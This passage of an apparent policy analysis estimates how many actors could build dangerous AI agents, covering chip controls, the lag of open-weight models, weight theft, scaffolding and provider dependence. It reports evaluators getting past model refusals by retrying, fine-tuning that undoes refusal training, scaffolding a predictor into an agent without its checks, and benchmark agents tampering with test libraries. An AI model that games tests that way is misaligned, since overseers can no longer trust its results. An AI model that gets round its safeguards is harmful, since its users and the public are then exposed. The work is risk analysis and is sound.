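Critics of chip controls argue that the controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers and so help China stop needing American technology sooner. Liang and Li report in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale* that at least nine Chinese vendors have shipped AI chips or secured orders, and they say US controls sped up the shift to domestic chips. Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

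Supporters of export controls reply that China's industry is growing from a very low base. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That estimate looks too low, since on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase over 2026 would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's current output. CFR argues more convincingly that if controls were lifted, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

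It is also unclear how much of the growth in Chinese chips comes from American policy. Epoch AI notes that when the United States lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. China seems to want its own industry whether or not the United States will sell. But Epoch AI also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, and to accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they can't, so export controls probably do push some buyers towards Huawei.

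Export controls can speed up the development of China's chip industry and still leave China with fewer chips for several years, because they also deny the industry lithography machines and memory chips. Until about 2030, the shortage probably means fewer or slower Chinese trainers. If the industry then no longer depends on foreign suppliers, the US government will be unable to limit the number of Chinese trainers by restricting what Nvidia and TSMC supply, and any limit based on chips will need the Chinese government's agreement.

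## Open-weight releases and the lag behind closed models

Training costs and chip shortages limit how many developers can train a dangerous model, but they matter much less once somebody publishes the weights of one. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model without paying to train it.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can keep and share copies on private machines.

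The published model may still refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often easily undo the training behind those refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the same model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (programs that attack a software flaw), but that the model may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

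An open-weight release mainly increases the number of actors who can run a model, rather than the number who can train one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that information, outsiders can use and modify these models but can't repeat the training from the release alone.

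Many people also lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips.

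People who have a model's weights can also make it more capable. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every improvement came from post-training, the later stages of training. Since GLM-5.2's weights were public, anyone with enough chips and skill could have tried something similar. A model released below the danger threshold may therefore cross it after someone else trains it further.

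### Who publishes weights, and why

If six labs can train a dangerous model and five keep it private, the sixth can still give it to everyone by publishing the weights. This has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse. If each lab independently had a 20% chance of publishing, there would be a 74% chance that at least one did. The number of actors able to build dangerous agents therefore depends on the least cautious lab able to train the model.

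Few labs are in that position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, only 23 of which beat every earlier one. In April 2026, the leading open models came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its June release, and Moonshot has since led with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) also lists Alibaba and Meta among the main developers of open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon also release some open models, but the best ones have recently been Chinese.

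These companies release open weights mainly because it helps their business. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese labs need to appear close to the frontier to raise money and attract users. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving away its Llama models cost Meta less than it would cost a company like OpenAI. Nvidia presumably benefits when people buy more chips to run open models. There is also plenty of demand for open models, which let customers keep their data on their own machines and governments avoid depending on a few foreign companies.

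A company may stop releasing model weights when its interests change. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, although by October Lambert's lecture listed Muse among the open-weight families. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money, perhaps as early as late 2026, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. The number of companies releasing capable open-weight models could therefore fall even if none of them became more cautious.

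A government could also forbid the publication of weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, thinks such bans can't work. He argues in Interconnects that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to customers at scale, so if the United States banned publication, another country would eventually publish an equivalent and Americans would download it. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against a ban enforced by both the United States and China, since nearly all the developers able to release such models are in those two countries.

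### How far behind open models are

If a closed model crosses the danger threshold first, the lag determines how long the number of builders stays small. Estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had been an average of three months behind the best closed models since January 2023. It found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To calculate the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the gaps between the two dates.

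The length of the lag depends heavily on the phrase "not significantly better". The researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every score, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring its central score to be higher would have made the lag six months. Four months is therefore the time until an open model has plausibly caught up, though it will probably still be the weaker of the two.

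The measured lag depends even more on the choice of benchmark. An independent 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had already reached. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. The lag at the time of the analysis was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

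The lag is most likely longer on private tests because open-model developers train more heavily for the public ones, or let some of the public questions slip into their training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also thinks that public benchmarks are easier to overfit, and expects open models to stay six to nine months behind. But private tests may somewhat overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score.

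For hacking, AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks against whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it rests on only a few simulated networks. CAISI's tests support the four-month figure for hacking, but they put GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

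Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

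More people can use a model once it runs on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that new models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An individual therefore doesn't need 18 H100s to get last year's frontier performance. The finding is over a year old, so the delay may have changed.

### The latest comparison

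Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka starts from the day the developer published the weights and looks back to the day when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high:

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
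|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

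These figures give a rough idea of how much time restraint by the leading releasers could gain. If no Chinese lab had published its weights, the best open model on that day would probably have been Ergo, and open models would have been 84 days further behind closed ones. The real difference might be larger, because American developers can learn from Chinese releases. Restraint by Moonshot alone would gain less time, since other Chinese labs have published strong models too.

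### Why the estimates disagree

Raschka measures the lag at release, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in its first month because no better open model replaced it. If each new leading open model is three months behind at release and one appears every four months, the lag grows from three months to seven before each replacement and averages five. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between releases.

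Even two indexes from the same firm can rank the same models differently. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On the index that Raschka uses, it only matched Fable 5.1.

The estimates also differ on whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The results differ partly because DeepSeek-V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was only about four months behind a month later. A trend that starts before R1 therefore shows open models catching up much more than one that starts after it.

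In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the downward trend in open models' lag on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla's figures put open models 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, with that length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that.

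All of these measurements start from the public release of a closed model, although its developer may have had it for months. Epoch AI notes that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, so open models are further behind the frontier than the figures suggest. The measurements also cover only gaps that open models have already closed. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, no open model had matched it by mid-October.

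For dangerous capabilities, the lag estimates of six to ten months are probably a better guide than those of two to four. A builder who wants to attack a real network needs a model that can handle problems its developer didn't train it for, and private benchmarks test this better than public ones.

### Distillation and theft

Lambert thinks distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) probably explains much of how open models keep up, because their developers constantly use the strongest closed models available. It is hard to say how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

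Ho estimated for Epoch AI that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power. Suppose it saves a follower two-thirds of the computation needed to match a given model. If that requirement falls tenfold a year anyway, a follower without distillation would have to wait almost six months for the same saving. If it falls threefold a year, the wait would be a year. On these assumptions, the lag could easily be twice as long without distillation.

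Lambert expects distillation to matter less in future, because models now learn more through trial and error on tasks (reinforcement learning) than from a stronger model's answers. Interconnects goes further and predicts that new rules against distillation won't decide how far open models fall behind. However, the source who spoke to The Business Times said American safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next model. Both could be right if the safeguards delay a lab once, by a few months, and the lab then learns to do without its rivals' answers.

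Theft of the weights would remove the lag almost entirely, because the thief would have the same model as the developer. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases, the developer had already shared the weights outside the company.

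Neither model was the best in the world at the time, and Meta soon began publishing its models anyway, so these leaks are weak evidence of what would happen if someone stole a frontier model. Much would depend on whether the thief published the weights. If a government stole a model and kept it secret, one more actor would be able to build dangerous agents, and measurements of open models would not detect the change. Publishing the weights would have the same effect as a release by the developer.

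### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can also publish a model while trying to leave out its most dangerous abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

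Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.5 percentage points. The removal reduced that gain by about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The reduction looks larger as a failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can usually try again after a failure. Maier nevertheless considers Moonshot's account unusually frank for a launch announcement, most of which was a list of benchmark gains.

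How well such a reduction lasts depends on when in training the developer makes it. Research generally finds that leaving dangerous material out of pre-training is more durable than teaching a finished model to refuse requests or to forget the material. Refusal training mostly hides knowledge that the model still has, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. If the model never learned the material, someone has to find it and train the model on it, which takes more data, computation and expertise. A determined group can still do this, and can sometimes get the same result by putting the missing information in the prompt.

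Moonshot's reduction is probably less durable than that. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3 and differs mostly in post-training, so whatever the base model had learned about hacking is presumably still there. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot can't remove because its customers want it. GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add to an unchanged base model, and a group with enough chips could use the same approach to restore what Moonshot removed.

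Moonshot's decision also applied only to its own model. Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it advertised in its launch announcement as having "emergent cyber capabilities".

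## Turning an existing model into an autonomous agent

In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users to the flaws those fixes repaired. Epoch AI didn't have to train a model for this, because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3.

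Anyone who wants an agent can train a model from scratch or put a scaffold around a model somebody else trained. If that model isn't good enough, they can also train it a little further on the kind of work the agent will do.

### What a scaffold does

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a scaffold as three procedures. One builds the text that the model sees, one carries out the model's chosen action and records the result, and one decides when to stop. The whole program looks roughly like this:

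```
state = start(goal, tools)
while not finished(state):
    context = build_context(state)       # goal, tools, history, notes
    action  = model(context)             # the model proposes one action
    result  = execute(action)            # ordinary software carries it out
    state   = update(state, action, result)
```

Suppose the goal is to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of tools and an empty history. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the error message to the history. It then sends the updated history to the model, which outputs a command to open the file named in the error. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

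The model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold resends the history each time. This makes long jobs expensive. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step and 60,000 at the sixtieth, or about 1.8 million in total. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that open-weight models used 1.3 to 3.7 million tokens for each programming task they solved.

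An agent's history can grow longer than the model can read at once, so many scaffolds have the model summarise its older steps, keep notes in files, or maintain a plan that it sees at every step. Tools also extend what the agent can do without any change to the model. A tool can be anything that software can operate, such as a web browser, a command line or a bank account.

A scaffold can also run several copies of the model together. One copy divides up the job, gives each part to another copy with its own history, and combines the results. The copies work at the same time, and no single history has to hold everything, but each copy adds to the cost.

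### Chips, money, people and time

The two routes need very different resources. Apart from Barnett's chip counts for training and running a frontier model and Epoch AI's estimate of training costs, the entries below are rough orders of magnitude:

| | Train a frontier model | Train an existing model further | Add a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 to 100,000 | Eight to a few thousand | A few, or none with rented access |
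| Money before first use | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Thousands to millions of dollars | Almost none |
| People | A large specialist team | A few machine-learning engineers | One programmer |
| Time | Months, after years of research | Days to months | Hours to days |

According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), mini-SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for programming, is only about 100 lines of Python. Most operators don't need to write that much. Wang and colleagues ran open-weight models inside Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, just by using the settings for connecting a different model. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a scaffold for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters that run on Windows computers.

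### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

If a clever scaffold could make any model dangerous, keeping the best models private would achieve little. Researchers have tested how much scaffolds add by running one model in several of them, and several models in one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems:

| Held fixed | What changed | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
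|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 49.0% | 73.2% | 24.2 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 76.8% | 24.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent to PatchPilot | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 points |

A better scaffold raised the older model's score almost as much as switching to a better model did. But Opus 4.5 scored less than a point higher with the elaborate OpenHands scaffold than with the 100-line one. Perhaps newer models can plan and recover from errors without the help that older ones needed.

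Tests of newer models on other engineering tasks give similar results. *SWE-Serve* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 53 tasks. Both solved 75.5% in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. In their developers' own scaffolds, Sol solved 73.6% and Opus 69.8%. These drops of three and nine runs out of 159 may be chance, but the results give no sign that a developer's own scaffold is a great advantage.

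Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, while the model explained 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold affected cost more than it affected accuracy. The model probably explained little because most of the tasks are now easy for all three models. On a harder set of 51 tasks, with every model run in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, scores ranged from 52.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 88.2% for Kimi K3.

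Other comparisons find much larger scaffold effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. By contrast, six frontier models run in the same standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro. *Mingbird* cites a comparison of five models on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one scaffold and 6 in another.

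The experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in total. About a quarter of the variation in scores came from the scaffold and from how well it suited each model. But the scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer at all than in how good its answers were, so a bad scaffold seems mainly to keep a capable model from finishing the task.

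That would explain why a bad choice can halve a model's score while a choice between two decent scaffolds makes little difference. Since decent scaffolds are free, a builder with no special talent for writing them isn't far behind one with a great deal. (The models in the medical study had 26 to 120 billion parameters, and stronger models may depend on the scaffold less.)

A capable model is much harder to replace than a scaffold. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites a finding that changing the model within a fixed scaffold can double or triple the share of problems solved. But builders can now combine capable published models with free scaffolds. For example, Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent solved 97.5% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, compared with 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The gap was wider on the 51 harder tasks, where Kimi K3 solved 88.2% and Claude Opus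 5 solved 98.0%.

### Further training for agent work

A builder who has the weights can also train the model to be a better agent. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed the cheap improvements then available, including scaffolds and training in the use of tools. They estimated that most of these improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Developers now routinely use these methods, so a builder who starts from a current model already has much of that gain.

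The cheapest method is to train the model to imitate records of another agent's successful work. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of such records would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Eight H100s could do this in under three days at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $1,600 if each H100 rents for $3 an hour.

Training by trial and error costs more than training by imitation, because the model must make many attempts for each thing it learns. At 2.5 million tokens each, 100,000 attempts use 250 billion tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the attempts alone take roughly 20 times as much computation as the imitation training. That would cost about $33,000 at the same rent and utilisation. A model ten times as large would cost about ten times as much.

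The harder part may be getting good tasks. Each one needs an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded, and a faulty check can teach the agent to cheat. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of their benchmark's 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems flagged by automated audits. Some agents had tampered with the software libraries the tests relied on. A large lab can pay for this work on thousands of tasks, but a small group would probably have to use published tasks or copy other agents' results.

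Even so, further training costs far less than building a frontier model. A well-equipped team can gain a lot from it, as Z.ai did in going from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on the same base model.

### The cost of running agents

A scaffold costs almost nothing to write, but an agent uses chips for as long as it runs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

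The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down.

Exam questions are much shorter than most agents' jobs, though, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a less dramatic fall in prices. After adjusting for quality, Zhu finds that AI prices roughly halved each year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to offset the lower price of each one. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's estimate of the yearly rate by about two-thirds.

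These findings are compatible. A buyer who is satisfied with last year's performance can get it for much less, but many buyers choose newer models that produce longer chains of reasoning. A builder who only needs to reach a fixed danger threshold is more like the first buyer, so the 13-fold figure is more relevant, although it may not hold for jobs lasting weeks.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI forecast, provides the figures for a rough budget for running a large group of agents. It estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week, so this means 33 to 167 million agents. If a fifth of that computing power served customers at current prices, it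 would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At the geometric middle of each range, that fifth would run about 15 million agents and bring in $3.7 trillion, so customers would pay roughly $250,000 per agent per year. Pairing opposite ends of the ranges gives $80,000 to $800,000.

At $250,000 a year each, running 1,000 of the best agents for three months would cost about $62 million. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which is about 25 times the number of the best agents they could run. If the cost per agent falls in proportion, 1,000 DeepSeek agents would cost about $2.4 million for three months. A small operator would probably pay more, because it couldn't keep its chips as busy as a large data centre can.

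If prices then fell 13-fold in a year, the two groups of agents would cost $4.8 million and $190,000. If prices fell 4.7-fold instead, the costs would be $13 million and $520,000.

Running costs therefore keep most individuals, but not a large company or a government, from operating a thousand top agents for months. They do little to stop anyone whose plan needs only one agent for a short time. At the price of the Firefox test, $1 million would pay for 1,000 such exploits. Running costs mostly limit how much each operator can do, rather than how many operators there are.

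A shortage of chips could make that limit tighter. The world's capacity to run agents is growing (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), but demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Barnett points out that a model that becomes dangerous only when it works on a problem for a very long time may need a large cluster, which governments could already be monitoring under a treaty. Such monitoring wouldn't help with a model that is dangerous after a few hours on eight chips.

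### Putting a scaffold around a predictor

Building a model that only predicts would not prevent this. Bengio and colleagues accept that Scientist AI, which is designed that way, would become an agent if someone fed its outputs and new observations back into the next question. Its lack of memory between questions is no obstacle, because an ordinary language model also starts afresh at every step and the scaffold supplies the history.

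The scaffold would need one extra stage, because Scientist AI gives probabilities instead of proposing actions. At each step, the software could collect some possible actions, perhaps from an ordinary language model, and ask for the probability of success after each one:

P(goal reached | history, action).

A program built around the system would carry out the action the system rates most likely to work, add the result to the history, and repeat. This loop supplies the goals that Bengio and colleagues left out and the ways of acting on the world that they restricted. The system's honesty doesn't prevent this misuse, because a malicious user wants an honest estimate of what will work.

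An agent built this way would be slower. With 20 possible actions at each step, the predictor has to make 20 predictions where an ordinary agent makes one choice. If that raised the cost of a $1,000 job to $20,000, and prices fell 13-fold a year, the job would cost $1,000 again in about 14 months.

The agent might also be less competent, because a pure predictor would lack the training that ordinary agents get in recovering from their own mistakes over long tasks. But accurate probabilities might make it a better planner. The published scaffold comparisons can't settle this, since they test models already trained to act.

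Even the intended use of Scientist AI is close to an agent's loop. Bengio and colleagues want it to form theories, propose the experiments that would best distinguish between them, and learn from the results. People carry out the experiments, and the aim is to gain information. A user could replace the people with software and choose a different aim without changing the model.

Bengio and colleagues warn that asking a Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because the plans most likely to succeed may resemble those of a system trained to maximise a reward. They also suggest that a Scientist AI deliberately turned into an agent, with other copies checking its actions, could be a good starting point for a safer agent. However, anyone who has the weights could leave out the checks.

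A lab that builds only predictors therefore makes a hostile operator's work somewhat harder, but it doesn't stop an operator who can get unrestricted access to a capable enough predictor.

### Which builders scaffolding adds

Scaffolding greatly increases the number of operators, because almost anyone who can use a capable model can turn it into an agent. It doesn't directly increase the number of trainers, because someone who can write a 100-line scaffold may still lack the chips, data and experience to train a frontier model. Fewer operators can train an existing model further, since that takes more skill and usually access to the weights. The number of trainers could rise if agents become good enough at AI research to make training much cheaper.

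A lab's restraint achieves much more if it withholds a dangerous model than if it releases the weights and only declines to build a scaffold. Other people can build a scaffold for a released model within days, whereas if the lab keeps the model to itself, they have to find another that is equally capable.

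## Dependence of agent builders on a few model providers

An operator without a capable model can rent one. The scaffold sends each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent stops working if the provider stops answering. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer the same day. Any agent that relied on those models had to switch to another model or stop.

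If thousands of operators depend on a handful of companies for their models, restraint by those companies could achieve far more than you would expect from the number of operators. But that is true only if the operators can't get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

### How concentrated the market is

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Outside China, almost all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine of the 30 let users choose between providers, but others did not, including HubSpot's tool for building business agents, which supported only OpenAI's models.

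The researchers found 95 candidates by searching with language models. They kept general-purpose agents that the public could use without programming and that had either a large audience or a major developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. They collected 45 facts about each agent from public documents, without testing the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 commented in any detail.

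The index is good evidence about popular products but weak evidence about dangerous operators, because its selection rules exclude agents that companies build for internal use and agents that take programming to set up. Someone who writes a 100-line scaffold for a downloaded model would not appear in it.

Usage data are more recent. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models, and over 200,000 teams had used it by the time of Vercel's first report. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) give the figures for April to July 2026. For August, Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives the share of tokens, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*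 (2026) gives the share of spending.

| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By October the share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Spending is still concentrated. In July the four largest frontier labs took 89% of it, and Anthropic alone took 65% with 30% of the tokens. Vercel explains that customers send cheap, high-volume work to open models and keep paying for closed ones where mistakes are costly.

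Gateway figures probably exaggerate the open models' share of the whole market. *国产大模型到底在多大程度上冲击了Anthropic?* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, points out that data from OpenRouter, a similar service, leave out large companies' direct contracts, purchases through cloud platforms and subscriptions. A survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm a16z put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%, whereas OpenAI took only 16% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June 2026. The survey data are also older, from 2025. The leading company varies by source, but in each source a few companies receive most of the money.

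Even the open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway mostly passed through a provider. In its monthly shares up to July, Vercel counted only the four Chinese labs that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Any of them could refuse a customer, but the refusal would achieve little because the customer could then rent the same weights from another hosting company or run them on its own chips.

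### What a provider can do

A provider can check who its customers are before selling to them. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before using some of its models. A provider can also monitor requests, train the model to refuse some of them, block others with separate filters, and limit how fast a customer can send them. If these measures fail, it can close the customer's account.

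Anthropic combined several of these measures for Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concedes that probably no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways around its safeguards. It aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop successful attacks by monitoring use. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which presumably helps investigators connect requests that look harmless individually.

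The government's order covered access by any foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. Anthropic apparently couldn't quickly tell which people were using a model, although it could switch one off in an evening.

The suspension lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had added a new filter to block attempts to produce exploits, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

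During the suspension, customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel takes this to mean that the customers had changed. The model had been out for only about four days before the suspension, though, so most interested teams probably hadn't had a chance to try it.

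Other customers lost access for different reasons:

- **Windsurf.** In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it sold directly to this coding tool, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf bought access to Claude through other companies and offered its users a discount on Gemini.
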